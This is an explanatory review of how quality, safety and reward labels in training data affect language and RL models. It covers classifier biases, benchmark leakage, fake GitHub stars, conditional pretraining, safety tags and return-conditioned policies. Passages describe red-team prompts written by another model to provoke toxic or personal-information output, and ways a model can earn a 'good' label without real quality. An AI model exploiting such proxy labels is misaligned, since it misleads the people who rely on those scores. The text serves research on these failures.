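Some features that raise a score have little to do with quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca classifier gave shorter documents higher scores. Adjusting the lengths in the trusted set did not remove the bias, which disappeared only when they also trained the classifier on shorter web documents.

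Other classifiers are trained on grades instead of a trusted set. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, a large language model graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model was trained to reproduce the grades. The ratio formula doesn't apply to such a classifier, but it can still give a high score to a page that has the style of educational writing without the substance.

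Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones. The average score rose with all three, from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's. With a pass mark of 3, 5 to 7 percent of pages failed in their original form but passed after rewriting, depending on the classifier.

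FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed its scores least on average, but it was the easiest of the three to fool at the strictest setting. With a pass mark of 4, it accepted about 1 percent of the rewritten pages. A developer who compared average scores would still have picked it.

Rewriting may have made some pages clearer, which would justify part of the increase. To check the language model's grades, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to grade 100 pages by the same instructions. The human grades averaged 0.77 points lower. These pages were among those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. Still, some of the classifier's error evidently comes from the language model it imitates.

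### Benchmark questions near the top

These classifiers also favour text that looks like an exam question, which complicates the evidence that filtering works, since most of that evidence consists of exam-style benchmarks. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English language models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this preference by hiding 35 benchmark questions among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranking all 100,000 with four quality classifiers. Fifteen questions came from MMLU (school and professional subjects), ten from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions). Each question was a separate document that included its answer.

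The classifier from DCLM, an open project for building training data, ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 percent. If a developer keeps only that 5 percent, any such question already in the web data becomes about 20 times as common in the remaining data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high, though less consistently.

Each classifier's training probably explains these results. DCLM's trusted set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of artificial instructions and answers, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Short questions followed by direct answers are much more common in that set than on the web at large, so the classifier scores them highly. Under FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions, material suitable for teaching in schools gets high grades. Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier on grades for accuracy,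 clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and it did not push the benchmark questions towards the top.

The experiment is small, and its questions were cleaner than most leaked copies, which share a page with menus and advertisements, so real copies may rank lower. Still, Godey and colleagues observe that the classifiers known for producing strong models from little data also ranked the questions highest. Their own models had weaker benchmark scores than most competitors of similar size, but when a language model judged samples of the models' writing, it tended to prefer the versions trained mainly on this filtered text. Part of the benchmark gain from filtering may therefore come from practice with exam-like text, even where no test question has leaked.

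Benchmark questions do leak into training data. Godey and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, two generations of open language models, for the exact wording of MMLU questions. They found 1 percent of the questions in OLMo-1's data and 24 percent in OLMo-2's. OLMo-2's data included web text filtered with the DCLM classifier, and one educational website in it reproduced much of MMLU's electrical engineering section.

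Both percentages are rough estimates. Some matches are meaningless, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear anywhere, and the search misses copies with different formatting. Filtering also only removes pages, so it can't increase the number of different questions in a given collection, though it can make the remaining ones a larger share of the text. The classifier could therefore have contributed to the rise from 1 to 24 percent only if it kept pages that OLMo-1's filter would have discarded, or if OLMo-2's developers filtered a larger part of the web to get enough text. The two datasets also have different sources. Counting the questions in the same web archive before and after each filter would separate these causes.

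It's also unclear how much the leaked questions raised test scores. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the matched questions than on the rest of MMLU. But Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which come from other developers, also scored higher on the matched questions, by 5.4 and 8.4 points. Their training data may have included copies from elsewhere on the web, or the matched questions may simply be easier. Godey and colleagues caution against treating the gap as proof of memorisation.

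### GitHub stars as a quality label

Some quality labels come from counting what people do. On GitHub, the main website for sharing software, users can give a project a star to show appreciation or to bookmark it. Several developers of code-writing models have used a project's star count as a sign of good code.

Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested stars as a quality filter by training models of 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript code. They trained one on code from all the projects in their collection and another only on code from projects with at least five stars. The filter removed more than 60 percent of the data and made the model worse in all three languages. On two sets of programming problems, the share it could solve within 100 attempts fell by 3 to 6 percent. It also became worse at filling in a missing line of code, with the share of lines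 it reproduced exactly in Java falling from 64 to 54 percent.

A smaller dataset could have caused some of this. But Ben Allal and colleagues point out that the two models' results on one benchmark diverged early in training, before a shortage of data should have mattered much. *OpenCoder* (2024) reports the same outcome with two 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same five-star cut-off. The filtered code was less varied. The model trained on it had a lower training loss, presumably because uniform code is easier to predict, so a developer watching only the training loss would have thought the filter was working.

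Star counts can also be used to label code without excluding any of it. *StarCoder* (2023), which introduced a 15.5-billion-parameter successor to SantaCoder, put a project's star count at the start of its files as a tag with five levels: 0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1000 and more than 1000. The tag was included only 20 percent of the time so that the model would also work without it. Users can then request code with the highest tag.

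The owner of a GitHub project can see its star count and has reasons to raise it, whereas the author of an ordinary web page may never have heard of the classifier that scores it. Merchants sell stars, often in batches of at least 50, and one such batch would move an unknown project from StarCoder's lowest level to its middle one. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looked for accounts that starred a single project and then went silent, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects within a short time. It found about 6 million suspected fake stars between July 2019 and December 2024, and 18,617 projects that had apparently run campaigns to collect them.

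Fake stars never made up more than about 1 percent of the stars given in a month, but 16.7 percent of the projects that received at least 50 stars in July 2024 had run a fake-star campaign. Some of this concentration follows from the researchers' definition, which counts a project only if it received more than 50 suspected fake stars in at least one month. It also occurs because buyers want enough stars to make a project look popular, which puts their projects among the popular ones.

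GitHub had deleted 90 percent of these projects by January 2025. He and colleagues infer from the deleted projects' names, and from similar projects that survived, that most were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Fake stars are unlikely to explain SantaCoder's poor results, because the trade in them surged only in 2024, after its developers had collected their data. More likely, popularity was a weak guide to useful training code even when the stars were genuine. Fake stars are an additional source of error for newer datasets. Most of the projects were active for less than ten days, so the number that end up in a training set depends on when its developers copy the code.

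## Language models trained with reward labels on their text

Researchers had used similar tags to steer the style of a model's output before StarCoder's developers tagged code with star counts. Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to human preferences throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. They tested three kinds of unwanted output, each with its own labeler.

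| Unwanted output | Labeler | Score | Requirement for a "good" token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Detoxify, a neural network trained on online comments | Estimated probability that a sentence is toxic | A probability below about 0.00056 |
| Personal information | Scrubadub, which combines search patterns with a network that recognises names | Detected items per character | Nothing detected in the sentence |
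| Untidy Python code | pycodestyle, a style checker | Violations of the Python style guide per character | No violations on the line |

The toxicity threshold was strict, and only about 5 percent of sentences met it. The models were small, with 124 million parameters.

The researchers compared ordinary training with five ways of using the scores. The first is conditional training, which uses the "good" and "bad" tokens. Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the model has trained on the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training makes the model less likely to produce low-scoring sentences. Reward-weighted regression keeps every sentence but multiplies its influence on training by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's score and β controls how much the score matters. Advantage-weighted regression also subtracts the score the model predicted at that point,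 so sentences that score higher than predicted count for more.

The researchers then generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the labeler. Conditional training gave the lowest average toxicity score, less than a tenth of that from ordinary training. Filtering was competitive and had the best score for code style. But on personal information and code, filtering moved the model's output further from that of GPT-3, a much larger model, than any other method. The two regression methods improved the scores only slightly.

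Early labelling also helped. On personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth.

Finally, the researchers attacked the models with prompts that another language model, InstructGPT, wrote to provoke bad output. The most effective prompts were the most likely to serve as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still had much lower average scores than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, by up to a factor of ten. The worst toxicity prompt for the ordinary model produced responses with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. But scores were still rising at that point, so a longer attack would probably have raised them further.

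### Scoring a model with its own labeler

All these scores come from the programs that supplied the training labels. A low toxicity score could mean that the model writes less abuse, or that it writes abuse that Detoxify misses. The attacks don't show which is true, because the search favoured prompts whose responses Detoxify scored as toxic. A prompt that produced abuse Detoxify misses would have counted as a failure.

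Bayes' rule gives a sense of how serious this could be. If a fraction r of some group of sentences earns the "good" token, and a fraction q of all sentences does, then

share of the group among "good" sentences = (r/q) × share of the group among all sentences

So a kind of abuse becomes more common only if it gets the token more often than the roughly 5 percent rate for text in general. Suppose 1 sentence in 1,000 is a veiled insult and 10 percent of these insults score below the toxicity threshold. Veiled insults then make up 0.2 percent of "good" sentences, twice their usual share, even though the average toxicity score has fallen.

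A strict threshold lets fewer insults through, because Detoxify must rate an insult as almost certainly harmless for it to pass. But it also makes q small, so any insult that does pass makes up a larger share of the "good" text than of the text as a whole. With the other two labelers, a "good" token only means that the program detected no problem, so q may be much larger. If Scrubadub detects nothing in 80 percent of sentences, a leak that it misses can become at most 1.25 times as common.

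Earlier studies that used human judges suggest that a large fall in a toxicity score mostly reflects a real fall in toxicity. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), people rated text from models detoxified by various methods. Their average ratings improved broadly in line with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. *DExperts* (2021) introduced a way to steer a model as it generates text, and included a human test partly because toxicity classifiers can rely on irrelevant features. Three people judged each of 960 pairs of texts. In comparisons with every other method, they rated the new method's output less toxic more often than the other method's.

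The agreement was weaker for the texts that Perspective scored as most toxic, where human and Perspective scores differed substantially after detoxification. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* discusses these as false positives (harmless texts with bad scores) and suggests that reducing the number of high scores further may not reduce toxicity as people see it. None of these human tests covered conditional training, so they support the result on toxicity only indirectly.

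### What could earn "good" without being good

Detoxify was trained on online comments, where abuse is often blunt, so it might miss a calm, formal argument, without insults or swearing, that some ethnic group deserves fewer rights.

Scrubadub looks for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. It could miss an address with the "@" and the dot spelled out as words, or a paragraph that identifies someone through their job, age and illness without giving a name. Its name recogniser also flags people, places and organisations of every kind, so a sentence about Napoleon's retreat from Moscow would probably get a "bad" token. A model can therefore improve its score by avoiding proper names, which does little to protect anyone's privacy. In the attacks on the conditionally trained model, some of the most effective prompts were lists of placeholder email addresses, numbered in order. Continuing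 such a list worsens the score but is unlikely to reveal anything about a real person.

The gap between label and quality is simplest for the style checker, which scores formatting rather than correctness. A function called `largest` that ends with `return min(values)` can be tidy and still return the smallest number, while correct code with a space missing after a comma gets a worse score.

### Measurements that do not depend on the labeler

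Korbak and colleagues took several other measurements that don't use the labelers:

- **Similarity to GPT-3.** They generated text with GPT-3 and calculated how probable each model found it. For code they used Codex, a related model for programming.
- **LAMBADA**, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The conditionally trained models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones.
- **GLUE**, a set of language-understanding tasks for which the researchers trained each model further. The conditionally trained models averaged 71.4 (toxicity) and 72.5 (personal information), and the ordinary models 72.1 on both.
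- **Variety**, measured by how evenly the model uses different words. Conditional training reduced it, though not severely.
- **HumanEval**, a set of programming problems with tests that check whether the code works.

The first four show that conditional training did little harm to the models' general abilities. They don't show whether the text was less toxic or leaked less personal information, so the only evidence of improvement there comes from the labelers.

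HumanEval is closer to what a user of the code labels would want, and its results were less favourable. The conditionally trained model wrote tidier code than the ordinary model but solved fewer problems. Only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Filtering also produced the code model least similar to Codex, so similarity to a stronger model is a poor guide to whether code works.

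The lower HumanEval result may be partly due to an unfamiliar test format, so it doesn't prove that the "good" token makes wrong code more likely. During training, a token came before nearly every line, but in this test the researchers supplied one at the start and blocked the rest. Testing the same model with a token before every line would show how much the format lowered the score.

### Tags for harmful text

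Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, labelled the worst text instead of the best. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and kept the worse score. They then inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text, using a number of tags equal to 5 percent of the text's length. Rates of 3 and 10 percent worked less well. Safe text never contained the tag, so the model learned what kind of writing tends to come with it.

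Nobody requests a label when using this model. Instead, a procedure called Safe Beam Search steers the model away from the tag. It keeps several possible continuations at once, and at each step it

1. extends each continuation by one token in several ways,
2. calculates how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next,
3. discards the half of the candidates for which the tag is most likely, and
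4. keeps the most probable of the rest.

The researchers measured how often a model with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, since even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safety training. A model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8 percent of the requests, and one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8 percent. Adding rewritten versions of harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate to 20.0 percent. When the researchers also used the tags and the search, the rate was about 8 percent.

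This is stronger evidence than a falling toxicity score, because the test measures how the model responds to requests instead of reusing the score that determined the tags. But harmful text that both classifiers missed has no tag, so the search does little to avoid similar output.

When the researchers added tags only during later training, the model complied with about 30 percent of requests. That model had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text and refusals, so the tags may not account for the whole difference.

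*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that received the tags and other safety material from the start of training, after 20 percent of it or after 60 percent. All the models trained on 600 billion tokens, and those that received the material later saw only safe text until then. With ordinary sampling, the models straight out of pretraining were safest when the material arrived after 20 or 60 percent. With Safe Beam Search, they were safest when it was there from the start. A model may therefore need long exposure to a label before the label can reliably control its output.

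### Five quality levels and written critiques

Cui and colleagues used labels to make models more capable. In their method, Introspective Training, the judge model also writes a one- or two-sentence critique of each document, and this critique can replace the five-level label.

The experiments tested models with 7.5 and 12 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension. Answer keys and program tests determine the scores, so a model can't gain just by producing text that the judge would rate highly. A model trained from scratch gained 5.6 points on average, with the largest gains in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 35.8 to 50.2. General knowledge scores improved less, and the score on one set of science questions fell slightly.

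The gains mostly persisted in the 12-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on trillions of tokens. After further training on code, its HumanEval score was more than 10 points higher with labels than without. In one of these comparisons, however, labels lowered the score on MBPP, another set of programming problems, by 4.7 points.

The researchers also compared labelling with filtering on mathematical text. They trained models on only the top grade, the top two grades or the top three, keeping the labels each time. Including the lower grades consistently improved the results. With only the top grade, performance eventually declined, which they attribute to repeating too small a set of documents.

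### Why "high" was often not the best request

The table shows the results Cui and colleagues got when they requested each label in turn. The first two columns of results come from a 7.5-billion-parameter model further trained on a mixture of text in which only the mathematics and code were labelled. The last two come from a version further trained on labelled code alone.

| Label requested | Average of 8 benchmarks | GSM8K | HumanEval (code-trained) | MBPP (code-trained) |
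|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 30.9 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Low | 46.6 | 21.2 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 32.4 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| High | 51.7 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 50.3 |

"Medium-high" gave the best average, 1.4 points above "high", but on GSM8K the top label was best. For the code-trained model, "medium-low" was best on both benchmarks, and "high" did worse than "low".

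The researchers suggest that the judge's instructions are partly responsible. The grading criteria include writing style, educational value and density of facts, which suit articles better than programs. One sample critique faults low-scoring code for being "a code snippet, not a written pre-training document". Cui and colleagues think the judge probably mistook conventional code for good code and gave high grades to standard, well-structured boilerplate.

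On HumanEval, raising the requested quality from "medium-low" to "high" barely changed the share of wrong answers, which went from 45.2 to 45.5 percent. But the share of programs that crashed because they used an undefined name rose from 3.1 to 12.2 percent, which accounts for the whole decline in the pass rate. On MBPP, wrong answers became slightly less common, but the share of programs that failed to import something they needed rose from 4.1 to 11.7 percent. The researchers say that requests for high quality led the model to use libraries missing from the test environment. Those programs might work on a computer that has the libraries, but an undefined name is a real defect. A judge that only reads code can easily overlook either problem.

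The rarity of the top grade may also be a cause. Only about 3.5 percent of the code earned it, so the model had few examples to learn what "high" meant from, and those examples were unusually uniform. Regrading the code with instructions written for programs, while keeping the top group the same size, would help separate the two causes.

Independent benchmarks can also mislead. In an early test on MBPP, requesting "high" cut the score of the model trained on mixed text from 49.6 to 21.8. With that label, the model gave its functions longer, more descriptive names, and the tests failed any function with an unexpected name. When the researchers put the required name in the prompt, "high" scored 59.4, compared with 52.1 for no label. But "low" scored 61.5, so the gain on this benchmark can't have come from asking for good code. It probably arose because only mathematics and code had labels in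 this mixture, so any label indicated one or the other.

### How the researchers chose the prefix

The main result for the model trained on mixed text, a score of 53.1, uses the label "medium-high", which the researchers chose after trying the labels on the benchmarks themselves. The comparison is fair because they gave the ordinary model the same choice of prefixes, but a developer without the benchmark answers might have requested "high" instead. Most of the benefit didn't depend on finding the best label, since "high" still scored 51.7, which is 4.9 points more than the ordinary model.

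The choice of prefix matters more for critiques. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's model, write 50 candidate prefixes in the style of the training critiques, ranging from harsh criticism to praise such as "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise," and tested them all on the benchmarks. The critique-trained model averaged 55.7, 2.6 points more than the model trained with labels.

The ordinary model also benefited from this search. Its average was 46.8 when it could use only the five labels or no prefix, and 49.6 when it could use the critiques, although it had never seen either in training. Critique training therefore added 6.1 points over an ordinary model with the same choice of prefixes, and label training added 6.3. On these figures, the advantage of critiques comes from the larger search for a good prompt, and training on them was no more effective than training on labels. Critiques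 let a user ask for something more specific than a single grade can express, such as accurate but concise code.

### Fine and coarse scores

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested how finely a score should divide the data. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier scores each page for educational value. For one model, they rounded the score to 3, 4 or 5 and put it before each document. For another, they kept one decimal place and wrote the score as a whole number from about 25 to 50.

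After 100 billion tokens, the model trained with fine scores averaged 47.3 over nine benchmarks, compared with 46.6 for the model trained with coarse scores and 46.7 for the model trained without scores. The model with fine scores needed only 60 billion tokens to match the final average of the model without scores, while coarse scores gave no speed-up.

These differences are small, and the researchers repeated only the runs that beat ordinary training. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from information about quality. Putting the same five new tokens before every document gave an average of 47.1, although they contained no information about it. The model may have learned to use the tokens as working space, since its attention to them varied with the quality of the text.

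When the score came after the document, so that the model had to predict it, coarse scores did better instead, with 47.1 against 46.8 for exact scores. Fan and colleagues suggest that predicting the exact score left the model less capacity for more useful skills.

The researchers left the score blank in all of these tests instead of requesting a top one, so they measured how scores affect learning, not what happens when someone asks for the best output. In the mixed-text experiment in Introspective Training, by contrast, the model trained with five labels averaged 46.8 when nobody requested a label, the same as the ordinary model, and improved only when someone did. Together, the two studies suggest that fine-grained scores can help a model learn even if nobody uses them later, while coarse labels mainly give the user something to request.

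Rounding a score can only remove information, but a finer score also lets the user make a more extreme request. How extreme a request is depends on the share of the data that has the requested label, which in turn depends on where the developer sets the cutoffs as well as how many there are. The two-token toxicity scheme labeled about 5 percent of sentences "good", close to the 3.5 percent of code that received the highest of five grades.

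Cui and colleagues set this share directly in one experiment on later-stage training data, where most documents had received similar grades. The judge compared documents in pairs, and the researchers used the results to rank them and gave the top label to the best 15 percent. This raised the benchmark average to 46.1, compared with 45.4 for the usual grades and 43.7 for no labels. The researchers also instructed the judge to check whether answers were correct when comparing pairs, so better judging may have contributed as much to the improvement as the larger top group.

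If 1 item in 1,000 is an exploit that always earns the top label, as in the earlier case, a perfectly trained model asked for that label produces more exploits the rarer the label is. Exploits make up 0.7 percent of its output if the label covers 15 percent of the data, 2.9 percent if it covers 3.5 percent, and half if it is the top score on a fine scale and covers only 0.2 percent. The model would also have few examples of that top score to learn from, only 2,000 in a collection of a million documents. A fine scale does let the user ask for a slightly lower score instead, which isn't possible with only "good" and "bad".

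## High returns that came from chance, and returns never seen in the data

A label can mislead even when the score behind it is exactly right. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always returns 1. The risky action returns 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.2. These returns are the real outcomes, so the score has no flaw to exploit. A developer records 1,000 attempts, half with each action. The 500 safe attempts each return 1, about 50 risky attempts return 2, and about 450 return 0.

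Every attempt that returned 2 took the risky action, so a perfectly trained policy asked for a return of 2 always takes it, whether the data contains a thousand attempts or a million. It earns 0.2 on average, a third of the 0.6 that plain imitation would earn. Asking for 0 produces the same behaviour, because every attempt that returned 0 also took the risky action.

In the equation U = V + X, the true quality V of an attempt is the average payoff of its action, and the label error X is luck. The risky action's error is +1.8 a tenth of the time and −0.2 otherwise, which averages to zero. The safe action has no error, so only risky attempts can score above 1.

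Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trace the problem to selecting for a high return, which removes the losing attempts that began with the same action. In the remaining data, the gamble always wins. This can happen even with a moderate target. In their example, one action always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the data contain both actions equally often, a third of the attempts that returned 1 came from the gamble. A policy asked for 1, the highest achievable average, gets −0.17 on average.

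Paster and colleagues add that the usual benchmarks hide this weakness, because Atari games and simulated robots behave almost the same way every time.

### When asking for a return works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out conditions under which a perfectly trained policy comes close to the return requested:

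- The environment is nearly deterministic. At each step, the chance that an action has something other than its usual result is at most ε.
- The data contain the target. From every starting point, at least a share α of the attempts earned the requested return.
- The target stays consistent, falling by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the decision transformer.

If an attempt lasts H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the request by at most

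ε(1/α + 2)H²

The user must also request the best achievable return to get the best possible behaviour. The policy is then optimal if there is no randomness (ε = 0).

The share α is the same as the selection fraction, so the guarantee weakens as the request becomes more extreme. In a one-step task with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.012 if a tenth of attempts earned the requested return, and 0.102 if a hundredth did. If only one in a thousand did, the bound is 1.002, which is more than the whole range of rewards. Lucky accidents are then as common as the requested return and could account for every example of it.

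Sometimes no target return leads the policy to reliably choose the best action. Suppose that a good action succeeds 99 percent of the time but made up only 1 percent of the recorded attempts, while a bad action succeeds 1 percent of the time and made up the other 99 percent. In 10,000 attempts, each action produces 99 successes. A policy trained on this data and asked for success chooses each action half the time, so it succeeds half the time, though always choosing the good action would succeed 99 percent of the time. Success and failure are the only possible returns, so the user can't request a better one.

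The amount of data needed can also be prohibitive when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe such a task with two routes. The better route can earn twice as much, but the recorded policy seldom took the rewarding actions along it. A total of 5 is about 98 times as common on the worse route, so asking a model for 5 leads it to that route. Only a total above half the number of steps identifies the better route, and in a 20-step task at most one attempt in 10 billion reaches such a total. The luck here comes from the recorded policy's later choices. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately can combine good steps from different attempts, so they don't need data that includes a complete good attempt.

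### Labels based on expected return

One remedy for luck is to label each attempt with the return that its behaviour earns on average. In the opening gamble, every risky attempt would then get the label 0.2 and every safe attempt the label 1, so requesting the top label would give the safe action.

Averaging out luck in longer tasks requires grouping attempts that show the same behaviour. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing that outcome doesn't help predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Their method, ESPER, trains one network to predict what the environment does next and another to sort attempts into groups that reveal the agent's behaviour but don't improve those predictions. ESPER then labels each attempt with an estimate of its group's average return and trains a policy on those labels.

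The paper compares ESPER with a decision transformer on three tasks where a perfect score is 1. On the gambling task, ESPER's best score was 1.0 and the decision transformer's was −0.02. On a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57, and the decision transformer did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 250,000. On Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to block, ESPER scored 0.99. The paper gives the decision transformer's best result there as 0.8 in its table but 0.2 in its text, so the size of ESPER's advantage is unclear. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings.

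Later methods estimate expected returns with a critic, a network that predicts the total reward an agent will get after taking an action. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) penalises the policy during training when the critic's expected return for its action differs from the requested return, and can penalise a shortfall more heavily. But the method divides this difference by the spread of possible returns, which makes the penalty more lenient towards actions whose returns vary widely.

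*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) addresses a different problem. On a simulated running robot, existing models barely changed their behaviour when the requested return changed. The paper's method, Q-Align DT, raises or lowers the request by a random amount and uses a critic to compare the actions the policy chooses before and after the change. This part of training corrects the policy only when the higher request produced the action with the lower expected return. The critic trains alongside the policy and learns from the actions the policy chooses when the request is raised.

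These methods replace luck with another source of error, since the critic's value estimates can be wrong. Chen and colleagues had conjectured that the decision transformer needs no special caution because it never optimises a learned estimate and so never exploits its errors. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealised conditions, their policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the request grows. This prevents erratic behaviour, but it also means that the largest requests lead to that action even if its estimate is wrong. They limit this danger by using only the critic's ranking of actions and by continuing to train the policy to match the data.

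Robot developers use related labels. According to *ALIGN* (2026), a study of how robot policies use such labels, *π∗0.6* turns differences in a learned score into a positive or negative label. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for handling objects on a desk, also gets its labels from a value network, by comparing the network's prediction with what happens over the next several steps plus a new prediction from that point. Luck within those steps still affects the label, although later luck averages out.

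### Conditioning on true success

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that asking for success never lowers the success rate, however random the environment is, as long as the label records whether an attempt truly succeeded and the policy learns its data perfectly. At first, this seems to contradict the gamble.

The one-step case shows why. Let π₀(a) be how often the recorded policy took action a, Q(a) the chance of success after it, and V the overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, the policy asked for success takes action a with probability

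π₊(a) = π₀(a) · Q(a)/V

An action twice as likely to succeed doubles its share relative to another. The new success rate is then

V · (1 + I), where I = (standard deviation of Q / V)²

Russo calls I the action-influence. It measures how much the choice of action affects success, and it can't be negative. In tasks with many steps, the relative improvement from any situation is at least I there.

The guarantee holds even when the gain is tiny. Russo considers two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, each taken half the time. Asking for success raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the possible improvement. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example with equal numbers of successes fits the theorem too. Choosing evenly between the two actions is far from optimal, but it raises the success rate from about 2 percent to 50.

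The guarantee doesn't cover the gamble because the objective is a high average payoff, not a return of 2. Russo shows how to convert numerical returns into success labels without changing the objective, by scaling each return to between 0 and 1 and marking the attempt a success with that probability. In the gamble, a payoff of 1 gets the success label half the time, and a payoff of 2 always gets it. Safe attempts are then labeled successes half the time and risky ones a tenth of the time, so a policy asked for success takes the safe action five times in six and earns 0.87 on average.

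### When success is a proxy

Developers more often define success as a return above some threshold θ. Russo treats this as a proxy and compares the gain it brings, from changing one action, with the gain from labels that record true success:

gain with proxy / gain with true success = √(Ĩ/I) · correlation

Here Ĩ is the action-influence calculated for the proxy. The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions. The correlation is between how good each action looks under the proxy and how good it really is.

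In the gamble, safe attempts always pass a threshold of 0.5, and risky ones pass it a tenth of the time. The proxy separates the two actions 1.23 times as sharply as true success does, and its correlation with true success is 1, so the gain grows from 0.27 to 0.33. With a threshold of 1.5, only risky attempts ever pass. The separation is then 1.5 times as sharp, but the correlation is −1, so the gain of 0.27 becomes a loss of 0.4.

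| Request | Share of safe choices | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | 50% | 0.60 |
| Success, under Russo's conversion | 83% | 0.87 |
| Return above 0.5 | 91% | 0.93 |
| Return above 1.5 | 0% | 0.20 |
| Highest expected return | 100% | 1.00 |

Russo illustrates the same trade-off with a 100-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent chooses once among 100 options, or arms, and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. The recorded policy picks arms at random. Ninety-nine arms average 0.5, but their rewards tend to be close to 0 or 1. The other arm averages 0.9, and its rewards usually fall near that value. Moderate to high thresholds improve the average reward much more than labels based on true success do. At extreme thresholds, the trained policy does worse than the random choices it learned from.

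The ordinary arms follow Beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. Both parameters are between 0.3 and 0.7. If every parameter is 0.5, the middle of that range, the averages are as follows.

| Threshold θ | Chance that the special arm passes | Chance that an ordinary arm passes | Share of choices going to the special arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
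| 0.80 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 20% | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Labels based on true success would give 0.507. The special arm reliably beats a threshold of 0.8, which ordinary arms usually miss. At thresholds above about 0.97, an ordinary arm is more likely to pass than the special arm because its rewards vary more. The differences are small in absolute terms, since even the best threshold gives the special arm only 3 percent of the choices.

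Russo also proposes a check that needs no new trials. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the recorded behaviour. When the label records true success, this divergence equals I, so a policy that has barely changed has barely improved. The check doesn't protect against a bad proxy. In the gamble, the request that lowers the payoff to 0.2 has a divergence of 1, higher than the 0.44 for the request that raises it to 0.87.

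Imperfect training also weakens the guarantee. Russo bounds the difference in success rate between a real policy and the ideal one by √(MΔ/2). Here Δ is the extra prediction loss over a whole successful attempt, and M accounts for differences between the situations in those attempts and the ones the policy will meet. For text, M is 1 because choosing a token only adds it to the text. Even then, an extra loss of just 0.00004 per token over a 500-token answer allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points.

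### Requests above anything in the data

People often want an agent to do better than any recorded attempt, so they request a return that never occurred. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so the data don't determine what the policy should do. The result depends on how the network happens to extend the patterns it has learned.

Chen and colleagues found that, on most tasks, their decision transformer achieved higher returns when asked for higher returns. On Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, asking for more than the highest return in the data raised its actual returns further. They concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

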